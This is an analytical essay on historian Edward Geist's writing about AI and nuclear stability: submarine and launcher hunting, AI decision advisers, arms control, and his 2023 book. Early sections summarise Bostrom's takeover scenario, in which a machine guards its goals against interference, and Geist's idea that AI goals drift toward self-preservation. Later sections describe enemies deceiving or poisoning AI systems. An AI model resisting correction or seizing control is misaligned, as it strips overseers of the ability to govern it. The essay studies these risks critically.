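# Edward Geist on how AI could destabilize nuclear deterrence

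## Geist's background and his first essays on AI, 2013–2016

Edward Geist is a historian of the Cold War and a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research institute that has advised the US Air Force since the 1940s. He writes about Russia, nuclear weapons and how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect the balance between nuclear powers. According to his profile at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), he comes from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a town the US government built during the Second World War to enrich uranium for the first atomic bombs. He received his doctorate in history from the University of North Carolina in May 2013, then held fellowships at RAND and Stanford. His dissertation compared American and Soviet civil defense, the plans for protecting civilians in a nuclear war, and his book *Armageddon Insurance*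 (2019) covers the same subject. While at Stanford, he also studied how the two superpowers used different technical assumptions in their models of a nuclear exchange. RAND's list of his publications starts in 2015 with a piece on advanced reactors and includes many studies of Russian forces and, more recently, papers on AI.

### Why deterrence depends on weapons that survive

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attacking by threatening retaliation. The threat is credible only if a country could still retaliate after being struck first. Nuclear powers therefore keep retaliatory forces, also called second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons meant to survive an enemy's first attack and strike back. Submarines are the main kind, because the ocean hides them. On land, countries use mobile launchers, trucks or trains that carry missiles and keep moving so that they are hard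 to find. Strategists call attacks on an enemy's weapons, rather than its cities, counterforce, and an attacker has to find the weapons before destroying them.

An example shows how demanding that is. If a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and its enemy has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. That leaves about a 65 percent chance that at least one boat survives, and one boat can destroy many cities. But if the chance of sinking each boat rises to 99 percent, the chance of sinking all ten rises to about 90 percent. Much of Geist's later work concerns whether AI could raise or lower an attacker's chance of finding and sinking each boat.

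Strategic stability is a condition in which adversaries have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate in a crisis or race for arms. First-strike stability holds when neither side could gain much by attacking first, because the other side's retaliatory forces would survive. Crisis stability holds when a confrontation does not itself push leaders toward using nuclear weapons through haste, fear or a misread warning. Arms-race stability holds when neither side sees a pressing reason to build more or better weapons.

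A measure that improves one kind of stability can weaken another. A machine that automatically fires a country's missiles when it detects that an attack has killed the leadership improves first-strike stability, because an enemy can no longer hope to escape retaliation by killing the people who would order it. But it weakens crisis stability, because a fault or false alarm during a tense week could start a war that nobody chose. Soviet engineers built a partly automatic system of this sort, Perimeter, in the 1980s. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) revisit the benefits in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, arguing that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

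### The 2015 essay against *Superintelligence*

Geist began writing about AI with a book review. In July 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, published his *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* It criticized *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Elon Musk had recommended the book and given $10 million to a group working on AI risk. Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had also voiced fears about AI.

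Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for a machine intellect far beyond human ability in nearly every field. In Geist's summary of his argument, a machine of human ability could improve its own design, then do so again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" might last days or only minutes. The machine or its owner would then have enough of an advantage to control the world. Bostrom also argues that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a machine told to make paperclips might convert the whole planet into paperclips. The machine would also protect its goals from interference, so people would have only one chance, before the explosion, to give it acceptable goals.

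Geist answered with the history of the field, beginning with the General Problem Solver, a program that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell of RAND wrote in the late 1950s. The user supplied a starting state, a goal and a set of rules. The program compared its current state with the goal, chose a step that reduced the difference, and repeated this until it reached the goal. Given enough computing power, it could solve any fully specified symbolic problem, and Simon and Newell tried to make it improve itself. It was poor at practical problems, most of which are hard because nobody has fully specified them. In the 1970s Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford concluded that almost any method of inference would do, because "the power resides in the knowledge."

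If Feigenbaum was right, a machine cannot become superintelligent just by improving its own methods of inference. It has to learn about the world, which takes experiments, failures and time. Geist was especially scornful of a scenario that Bostrom had borrowed from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a machine works out how proteins fold and then persuades a gullible person to order proteins by mail and mix them to make a primitive form of nanotechnology.

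In 2020 DeepMind's protein-folding program, AlphaFold, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurement. Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. That reliance on existing knowledge, rather than on reasoning alone, is much what Feigenbaum would have expected. Large language models also owe much of their ability to the vast quantity of text they absorb. But the history misled Geist about how hard it would be to give machines knowledge. Researchers in the 1970s had to enter it by hand, while modern systems extract it from data automatically. Since about 2024, developers have also made large further gains by training models to reason at length before they answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inference matters little.

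Parts of Geist's essay are out of date. He wrote that researchers had struggled to build machines that showed much evidence of intelligence at all, and that neural networks had yet to match the reasoning of older symbolic programs. Neither is true now. As an example of early hubris, he cited Simon and Newell's forecast that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and another would discover and prove an important new theorem. Computers reached that level in chess only in the late 1990s and took longer to prove such theorems, but AI systems have now proved results that mathematicians had pursued for decades. These advances affect Geist's argument because he based his demand for "extraordinary evidence" partly on how little machines had achieved.

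His argument from computational limits is stronger. A program that reasons needs a formal language for storing knowledge, and by the end of the 1980s researchers had proved that even very simple languages were intractable, meaning that in the worst case the time needed to answer a simple query grows exponentially with the amount of knowledge. For example, a program that has to check every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts faces about a billion combinations, and doubling the number of facts to 60 raises the total to about a billion billion. A computer twice as fast could handle only one more fact in the same time. Geist quotes Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, as saying, "No amount of knowledge can solve an intractable problem in the worst case." He adds that neural networks face the same trade-off between how much a system can express and how quickly it can reason.

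These are mathematical results, and later advances in AI have not changed them, but they prove less than Geist needed. A worst-case theorem establishes that some queries will take hopelessly long, but not how often such queries come up in practice or how far a machine could surpass human ability before they stopped it. As Geist himself points out, people are subject to the same limits and manage with fallible rules of thumb. A machine with better rules of thumb could outdo every human expert without solving a single intractable problem. The argument therefore rules out a perfect reasoner, which Bostrom had already conceded no physical computer could be, but not a machine far superior to humans. Geist continued to use the idea, applying it to the search for hidden weapons in his 2023 book and to superintelligence again in papers from 2025 and 2026.

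The essay describes EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could alter its own concepts, including its rules for discovering new rules. Lenat entered it in the 1981 national tournament of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic warships. Lenat, who had never played the game, gave EURISKO the rules and let it test designs in simulated battles. Experienced players laughed at its fleet, then lost to it. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, but the program found a completely different strategy and won again.

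Lenat claimed only 60 percent of the credit for himself, but the program needed his contribution. Most of its original ideas were bad, and it could identify pointless ones only through exhaustive testing. It also needed supervision to prevent pathological changes to its own control structure, and Lenat eventually restricted how far it could modify itself.

This led Geist to expect that real AIs would undergo "rapid goal mutation," probably toward some machine equivalent of the drives to survive and reproduce. He reasoned that a machine that grows more intelligent will invent new concepts and restate its problems in terms of them. Logical reasoning is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every question of logic, so no procedure can guarantee that a restated goal still means what the original did. If goals mutate this way, Bostrom's plan of instilling good values once, in advance,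 would fail.

One program from the early 1980s is weak evidence about all future machines. Undecidability rules out a universal test of whether a restatement preserves meaning, but engineers can still prove that a particular restatement does, or protect the goal and let only the rest of the system change. Geist established only that goals may drift.

If Geist was right that a machine's goals would change over time, Bostrom's remedy is in trouble, but the machines are no safer. A capable system whose goals drift toward self-preservation is arguably worse than one with fixed bad goals, because nobody could examine it once and rely on the result. Geist said the problem would also affect machines of human or lower ability, which he thought far more plausible than Bostrom's superintelligent ones. He nevertheless concluded that money for the "AI safety" research Bostrom proposed would be better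 spent on existing dangers. Yet his point about goals is a reason to do more such research, though perhaps of a different kind from Bostrom's. In another article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a defender of the superintelligence worry argued against the skeptic Michael Shermer that a machine needs neither consciousness nor emotion to be a threat, and that a mind built unlike ours might behave in ways we could not predict. Geist had already granted that consciousness was irrelevant, and a machine with changing goals would be about as unpredictable as any.

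### Nuclear danger from ordinary AI

Geist also claimed in the essay, though much more briefly, that AI needed little or no progress beyond the self-driving cars of 2015 to have devastating economic and strategic effects. His example was a program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, to develop drones that hunt submarines.

Missile submarines are good retaliatory forces because an enemy cannot keep track of them. Drones need no crew, and a navy could afford many of them. If they could follow each submarine and keep reporting its position, the ocean would no longer hide the submarines from an attacker. In the example of the ten boats, the chance of finding each one would rise toward 99 percent. AI would not have to think better than a person to do this. Geist wrote that it was enough for AI to make the technologies behind familiar threats "faster,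 cheaper, and more deadly."

The passage provides little evidence about submarines. Geist noted that the program existed but gave no figures for its sensors' range and did not consider how a submarine's crew might evade a pursuer. He expected the drones to upset strategic assumptions "in the near future," yet eleven years later nuclear powers still keep their most secure weapons on submarines. He later examined the question much more carefully, first in RAND workshops for a 2018 study and then in the 2023 book.

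Many others now share the broader view that unremarkable AI can raise nuclear risk. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) worry that current systems could amplify the blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation spirals and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. These threats to crisis stability would remain even if every submarine stayed hidden.

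### The 2016 article and the case for a ban

In the summer of 2015 more than a thousand AI experts signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. A year later Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, replied that a ban could not prevent a race that was already well under way. Defense applications had been bound up with AI research throughout its history. (The General Problem Solver, half of it the work of a RAND researcher, is a case in point.)

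He also thought the campaigners were looking at too small a part of the problem, because some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select and engage their own targets. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover a submarine-hunting drone that only reports positions, although such a drone might do more to unsettle deterrence than any battlefield robot. Nor would it cover decision support systems, which advise human decision-makers but do not fire weapons. A president might order a launch because such a system wrongly reported incoming missiles, but humans would still have made every decision to shoot.

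The campaigners had a better case than this might suggest. In *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, Conn (2017) noted that the United States and Russia had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of their arms race, and that the Pentagon had requested $12–15 billion for AI and autonomous weaponry for 2017. Geist could read the Pentagon's request as proof that a new race had begun. One can equally read it as a reason to agree a ban quickly, since weapons are easier to give up before armed forces depend on them. A World Economic Forum article (2016) also warned that an enemy might deceive any weapon with a degree of autonomy, or remotely corrupt its objectives with a purpose-built virus like Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges. A ban would remove that danger for the weapons it covered, and would still be worth having even if other dangerous systems required further measures.

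Geist proposed instead to "manage" the race, beginning with the researchers. He wanted people in AI and robotics to develop a security culture, which would include monitoring advances in weapons technology. He also wanted them to lay the basis for Track II diplomacy, or unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. During the Cold War, scientists from both blocs discussed test bans and missile defenses at the Pugwash conferences before their governments were ready to. Formal arms-control agreements on AI would come later and build on these unofficial talks.

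The steps come in this order because AI is hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but software is easy to hide, copy and change. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 studies, lists Geist among the scholars who stress this difficulty, and among those who would rely on norms, transparency and communities of experts where verification fails. Others in the review are more optimistic. Mauricio Baker argues that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on physical hardware such as computer chips. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth favor limits on specific, well-defined capabilities that both sides want to restrict and can check, and a narrow ban on some autonomous weapons might qualify.

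Other critics object to the phrase "arms race". *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that talk of an AI arms race rests on a mistaken view of the risks and creates new ones. Most of the scholars whom Hatz reviews also reject the label for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses, but they accept that there can be an arms race in its military applications. Geist was writing about those applications, so his claim is consistent with their view, though his title is broader than his claim.

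Diplomacy has since roughly followed the order he proposed, but with little progress. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never supplant human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch, which Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes as a sign of growing international consensus. The agreement covers nuclear command, the area that concerned Geist, but neither government offered a way to verify it. Meanwhile, New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless credits concern about AI with modest progress in reducing nuclear risks outside traditional arms control formats.

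Geist later co-authored *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, a 2025 RAND paper led by Benjamin Boudreaux. According to Hatz, the paper contrasts two attempts to control nuclear technology. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both had an interest in keeping the weapons from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain by joint restraint.

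This is a more political account than the one Geist gave in 2016. Researchers can talk across borders, and their talks may help governments toward a common view, but governments have to feel vulnerable before they will bargain. They may also find it hard to define what they are bargaining over. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude one transforms its position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. Negotiators of the 1968 treaty could draw the line at possession of a bomb, but the parties to an AI agreement would have to choose a point on a continuous scale and keep moving it as the technology improved.

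## The 2018 RAND study with Andrew Lohn: missile hunting and computer advisers

In May and June 2017 the RAND Corporation held three workshops on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Geist and Andrew Lohn, a RAND engineer who works on machine learning and cyberwarfare, wrote up the results in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). The paper examines two dangers. AI might help an attacker find weapons that a country keeps for retaliation, as Geist had suggested in 2015, and leaders might rely too heavily on AI for advice in a nuclear crisis.

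The first workshop, in Santa Monica, had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. They worked through four imagined conflicts, including one in which the New START treaty collapses and Russia gains a large lead in strategic weapons by the early 2030s. The second, in San Francisco, had 19 participants. Seven described their field as AI, five as national security, three as both and four as neither. The third, near Washington, presented the findings to 15 people, mostly policy specialists, including officials from the Army, the Defense Department and the State Department.

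The study is therefore a collection of expert opinion and gives no probabilities for any outcome. The participants spoke on condition of anonymity, so outsiders cannot judge their expertise. Geist and Lohn also thought that the AI engineers who took part were more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues, which probably left skeptics underrepresented. The participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could badly damage strategic stability, but not on how or why. That agreement is weak evidence that the damage will happen, and the study is more useful for its accounts of how it could happen.

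### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought AI would change little, because there is too little data and nuclear war is too complex. They believed that even the AI of 2040 would fail to tell real launchers from decoys, and that a machine would have to surpass people at nearly everything else before it could judge better than they do when to escalate. "Alarmists" thought AI might well make existing forces vulnerable, and many would not trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. Some of them had worked on earlier attempts to automate such tasks and had seen the programs perform badly.

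"Subversionists" were more concerned with what an enemy could do to an AI system. Researchers had shown that small, deliberate changes to the data a system receives could make it fail badly. Such attacks could help or harm stability. A country that knows how to fool an enemy's tracking system can again trust its launchers to survive. But a country that thinks it can fool an enemy's warning system may believe it can strike first without retaliation.

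At the San Francisco workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Perhaps surprisingly, a group that included a prominent AI researcher disagreed, arguing that most learning systems are inherently open to manipulation. Geist's later work on deception is much closer to the second group's view.

Geist and Lohn concentrated on a future in which AI outdoes people at more and more difficult tasks but still makes mistakes. They mostly ignored the extremes on either side, reasoning that the nuclear balance would stay roughly as it was if AI research stalled, and that nuclear weapons would be a side issue if superintelligence arrived and either saved humanity or destroyed it. AI has since developed much as they assumed, only faster. They expected that by 2040 a machine might play parts of a military war game better than any human,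 and mentioned that DeepMind was working on the computer game StarCraft. DeepMind's program reached the top rank of human players in 2019.

Their reason for leaving out superintelligence is less convincing. Even if nuclear weapons hardly mattered once a superintelligence existed, they could matter a great deal before then, because a government that expected a rival to build one first might threaten or attack the rival to prevent it.

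### Hunting mobile missile launchers

Russia and China rely heavily on mobile launchers. An enemy that cannot follow them has to bombard the whole area where they patrol. In the late 1980s a US research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to avoid this by using the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into targeting plans for crewed B-2 bombers to carry out. The technology was not good enough. By 2017 machines had become much better at recognizing objects in images and combining data from several sensors, so the idea looked more plausible.

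Geist and Lohn drew on a RAND model of the problem that accounts for the limits of sensors and image processing, the speed of each weapon and the radius within which it would destroy a launcher. The main difficulty is that a launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. If the flight took ten minutes, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher. (The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.) One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles could be enough if fired from close by. Even conventional weapons might be enough if fired from closer still, with flight times of a few minutes.

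A simple illustration, which is not RAND's, shows how delay enlarges the area an attacker must search. Suppose a launcher can travel at 50 km/h in any direction. Ten minutes after the attacker last saw it, it could be anywhere within 8.3 km, an area of about 218 square kilometers. After three minutes, it could be anywhere within 2.5 km, an area of about 20 square kilometers. The area grows with the square of the time, so cutting the delay by 70 percent cuts the area by 91 percent. Launchers keep mostly to roads, which makes the real area smaller, but it still grows with delay.

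AI can tell an attacker where a launcher is when the weapon is fired, but the launcher can move before the weapon arrives. A weapon that received new positions in flight and steered toward them would reduce the problem, though Geist and Lohn thought it would need extremely sophisticated guidance. The attacker would also need many warheads. At three W88s each, 100 launchers would require 300 warheads, not counting any aimed at silos, submarines or command posts. These figures come from unpublished work by two RAND researchers, Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, so outsiders cannot check what speed or terrain they assumed.

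In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, reaches a similar conclusion without using a model. He points out that an attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once, send their positions to its weapons, and hit them all before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. So much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate.

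Because an attacker in the model needs weapons close to the launchers, countries could reduce the risk by agreeing not to base or deploy such weapons within a certain distance of them. Inspectors would not have to examine any software, which would avoid the verification problem that concerned Geist in 2016. Workshop participants similarly suggested that sensor platforms might be easier to monitor and control than the AI that interprets their data.

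Without such a limit, the weapons could cause a crisis just by arriving. An attacker close enough to succeed would have only minutes to act and would feel pressure to take the chance when it came. The defender, seeing those forces gather around its borders, might decide it had to use its missiles or lose them.

A limit on basing would not stop a stealthy bomber or a submarine from approaching from far away, and a defender could not be sure that none had. Such limits have also lost political support. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the nearest precedent, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km.

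### Why a half-working system can be dangerous

The study's central claim is that AI could destabilize deterrence by working "just well enough to feed uncertainty." A government cannot see how well its rival's tracking software performs, so it has to act on an estimate. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the rival could destroy all its launchers in a surprise attack. In peacetime it can build more missiles or hide them better. In a crisis, if it believes an attack is coming, waiting carries, by its own estimate, a one-in-five risk of losing its ability to retaliate. Firing first or firing on warning then begins to look safer, even if the rival's system is useless.

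The rival may misjudge the system too. If its leaders overrate the software, they may take risks in a crisis or even attempt a disarming strike, which would fail and bring nuclear retaliation. This is why Geist and Lohn wrote that a nearly effective capability might be more dangerous than one that already works. If a system clearly worked, neither side would have to guess, and the weaker side could replace its mobile launchers if it had time. But a country that suddenly obtained a working system could disarm its rival first, which does not seem safer.

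Russia's behavior is Geist and Lohn's main evidence that fear of vulnerability matters whether or not the threat is real. In November 2015, in what looked like an accident but was probably deliberate, Russian television showed a briefing slide about Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a very large thermonuclear warhead and a range of up to 10,000 km. After an American first strike, it would cross the ocean and destroy a target on the US coast. Because radio hardly works underwater, the drone would have to evade defenses on its own, and Russian press accounts said it used AI to do so. Geist and Lohn read it as a response to American missile defenses and improvements in American counterforce. Russia probably meant it as a last resort, but it alarmed Western observers, who thought it looked more like a doomsday machine.

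Russia later renamed the drone Poseidon. Horowitz notes that analysts still dispute how close it is to deployment, though President Vladimir Putin announced a successful test in October 2025.

Around 2000, Moscow expected to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It later invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, apparently because it had begun to doubt that the mobile missiles would survive an attack. An enemy knows where silos are, so Russia would have to fire the Sarmat before incoming warheads landed, a policy called launch under attack. That leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

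These examples support only part of the argument. They show that a country that feels vulnerable will build new weapons and may adopt a more dangerous launch policy, but they don't show that AI caused the fear, since Russian complaints about American missile defense are decades older. No nuclear power has yet struck first because it feared losing its forces, so the evidence for an arms race is stronger than the evidence for the crisis that Geist and Lohn feared most.

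### AI as an adviser

The second case concerns decision support systems. In their companion article *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controlled the weapons. Once a program has beaten human officers in war games, commanders may treat its suggestions as equal to or better than those of human advisers. Some workshop participants could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence a decision about nuclear war. Others could easily imagine becoming comfortable with it, and the split seemed generational. Geist and Lohn worried that AI's success at everyday tasks, such as finding a route or answering email, would lead people to trust it on nuclear matters, even though nothing in the nuclear field had justified that trust.

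Experiments on automation give them some support. Horowitz cites work by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who asked people to monitor a set of indicators, some with the help of a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those without the aid did better. Those who had it missed events it failed to flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. A president deciding whether to fire nuclear weapons would presumably take more care than people doing a laboratory task. But he would have only minutes, and Horowitz argues that people under such pressure rely more on snap judgment.

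Advice about nuclear war is also unusually hard to test. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and there has never been a nuclear exchange, so developers have no real examples to train a system on. They can use simulations and exercises, but those contain the assumptions of the people who wrote them. Human advisers lack the same experience, as Geist and Lohn note. But officers generally know that they have never fought a nuclear war, while a program may give a confident answer to a question unlike any it was trained on.

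An enemy might also hack an AI adviser, tamper with its training data, or arrange what its sensors observe so that it reaches the wrong conclusion. An enemy could try the last without access to the system. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker who believes that a certain pattern of launches will look harmless to the AI even as the missiles approach. Here again, the belief is dangerous even if it is false, because the attacker could start a war expecting to win without retaliation. Testers can look for such weaknesses in advance, but only for the ones they think of.

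Geist and Lohn also considered how AI might help. Countries that plan to launch under attack depend on their warning systems, and in 1983 a Soviet system reported American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system had malfunctioned and reported a fault instead of an attack. Better sensors and software could make such alarms rarer. Horowitz adds that recognizing a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. But Geist and Lohn saw a drawback, because a government confident it could predict escalation might take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

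Geist and Lohn's most ambitious suggestion was for a country to give its rival a copy of the algorithm that advises it on escalation. The rival would then know which actions were likely to bring a nuclear response and would be less likely to provoke one by mistake. It might also escalate to just short of that point, or search the program for weaknesses. Geist and Lohn replied that a sound system should stay secure even if an enemy obtains it, since no country can be sure of keeping it secret. But the rival would have no way to check that its copy matched the program in use, and leaders could ignore the program's advice.

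The workshop participants thought the risk would be greatest just after AI made something new possible, and would fall as the technology improved and people learned its limits. Horowitz describes a similar course, in which people first trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. He warns that distrust is dangerous too, because operators might ignore a good system that had correctly identified a false alarm. Trust in nuclear warning systems would probably never reach the last stage, though, because people learn how far to trust a system by comparing its reports with what happens, and a warning system may produce many false alarms without ever facing a real attack.

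### Who decides to launch

The idea of letting a machine make the decision itself is much older than modern AI. In the 1950s the strategist Herman Kahn, then at RAND, described a "doomsday machine" whose computers would recognize an unacceptable provocation and retaliate automatically. He meant it as an example of how not to conduct nuclear strategy, but novelists and filmmakers liked it. Geist and Lohn found that real officials had little interest in it. Leaders wanted to keep the decision for themselves, and automatic retaliation would not help with most of their problems, such as forcing an opponent to back down or managing a crisis without a war.

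The Soviet Union came closest to automating nuclear retaliation. Soviet officials feared that an American strike would kill their leaders before they could respond, so they reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, that would fire the surviving missiles if it could not reach the political leadership. They chose Perimeter instead. According to most accounts, Perimeter would contact the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack and, if nobody answered, transfer launch authority to commanders in the field, who would still have to give the order. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it ever became fully operational. Russian media have reported that it still exists and uses some form of AI.

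Geist returned to the subject in December 2023, while promoting his book of that year, in an NPR interview that KBIA published as *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters*. He said that armed forces were "not so eager" to replace human decision-makers, though they were very interested in other uses of AI. He worried more that machines might bargain more ruthlessly than people than that they would be more intelligent. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued in the 1960s that a negotiator can gain by seeming irrational, for instance by throwing away a hearing aid so that the other side knows its threats will go unheard. A machine might make seemingly irrational threats more convincingly than a person could.

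The interviewer, Scott Simon, asked whether a third party could use AI to persuade the United States and Russia that each was attacking the other. Geist thought this was still "pretty difficult" because of the way governments confirm an attack. He also described the opposite mistake, in which a president takes a real attack for a false alarm and does not retaliate, and the attacker could win. An enemy that had learned to deceive an AI adviser would be trying to cause that mistake.

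Vice introduced a 2024 podcast interview with Geist by claiming that the United States, Russia and China were all looking to AI to take over the work of nuclear destruction. That claim went well beyond what Geist had told NPR. The introduction also quoted Geist's complaint, from his book, that nuclear weapons and AI inspire "an astonishing degree of magical thinking from otherwise intelligent people."

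Horowitz theorizes that countries that fear losing their retaliatory forces might automate anyway, because they may think the added speed and endurance worth some loss of reliability. A country that trusts its forces to survive has little reason to accept that loss. By this reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more inclined to automate than the United States. Horowitz also expects autocrats to be more willing, because they often distrust their own officers and a machine cannot refuse an order.

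Perimeter fits the theory fairly well. Soviet leaders turned to automation when they feared a disarming strike, but they still kept a person in the system. Horowitz acknowledges that there is almost no evidence so far about how armed forces will use modern AI in nuclear systems. If he is right, the two dangers in the RAND study are connected. A country that gets better at hunting launchers may push its rivals to automate their warning and launch systems, and could face a greater risk of accidental war as a result, even if it never intended to attack.

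Official promises have focused on keeping people involved. The United States said in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and China have also said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Russia is not on Horowitz's list of governments that have made this promise, and by his reasoning it is among those most likely to be tempted to let AI into such decisions.

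American and Chinese leaders went further in the fall of 2026, at least in words. In September, the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that both agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work.

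Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but its requirement is weaker. The 2024 agreement required human judgment, while Bessent's version requires only that a human be "involved," and an officer who approves a computer's recommendation after a few seconds meets that standard.

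## The 2023 book: why more data and computing may not reveal hidden forces

The 2018 study left open whether AI could ever find a rival's launchers and submarines reliably enough for a disarming strike. Geist returned to the problem in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Oxford University Press, November 2023). He asks whether AI could make nuclear war winnable by showing an attacker where every enemy weapon is, and whether this is likely.

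Geist writes in the book that "some nuclear wars are potentially winnable," a line that alarmed his NPR interviewer. In the transcript published by KBIA, Geist replied that this is true only if the enemy lets the attacker win, for instance by failing to retaliate. An attacker who could find and destroy all of the enemy's weapons would not need its cooperation, which is why finding hidden forces matters so much.

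### The hope of seeing everything

In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition used precision weapons and networked sensors to help drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The ground campaign lasted about 100 hours, and few coalition troops died. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, Herbert Lin (2025) recounts how the victory persuaded many military leaders that they would soon see the whole battlefield. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth." In 2001 William Owens, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in *Lifting the Fog of War* that American forces would see "everything of military significance" in a combat zone.

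The quarter-century in Fogleman's prediction is over, and Russia and China still rely on road-mobile missiles. The Gulf War itself gave reason to doubt that prediction. Coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, but the Air Force's postwar survey found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed a single launcher.

AI has revived the prediction, often as a warning. Lin cites two examples from the book. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, wrote in 2021 that sensors everywhere, combined with big data analysis, were making retaliatory forces vulnerable. A year earlier, the strategist Paul Bracken argued that AI would improve information fusion, the combining of reports from many sensors into one picture, so that together they would reveal more than each could alone.

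Geist thinks such forecasts repeat an old mistake. Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, notes that Geist traces this mistake to SAGE, a 1950s computer network that combined radar reports to direct American air defenses against Soviet bombers. In a passage that Lin quotes, Geist writes that new computers and networks repeatedly "fail to live up to expectations about their military effect," and he calls this "a straightforward implication of theoretical computer science."

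The history alone cannot establish that. SAGE and its successors had poorer sensors and much slower processors than armed forces have now, and those limits may have caused their problems. Geist therefore needs an argument that holds for any sensor and any computer. According to Lin, he offers two, one about knowledge and one about computation.

### Data that nobody can fully trust

An analyst needs a rule for which reports to ignore and which to discount, because reports can be unreliable. In the examples Lin quotes from the book, enemy agents may have planted a report of troop movements, a faulty sensor may have distorted the data on a missile test, and the meteorologists "might be drunk or simply incompetent."

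Lin explains that this rule has to come from outside the data. Suppose one satellite reports a launcher in a forest and another reports that the forest is empty. An analyst cannot tell from the two reports which satellite is wrong. The analyst could look up each satellite's past record, but that record is based on other reports, which may have been wrong too. A bad rule makes the computer's conclusions less reliable. Geist told NPR that a bigger computer cannot supply knowledge that its owner lacks.

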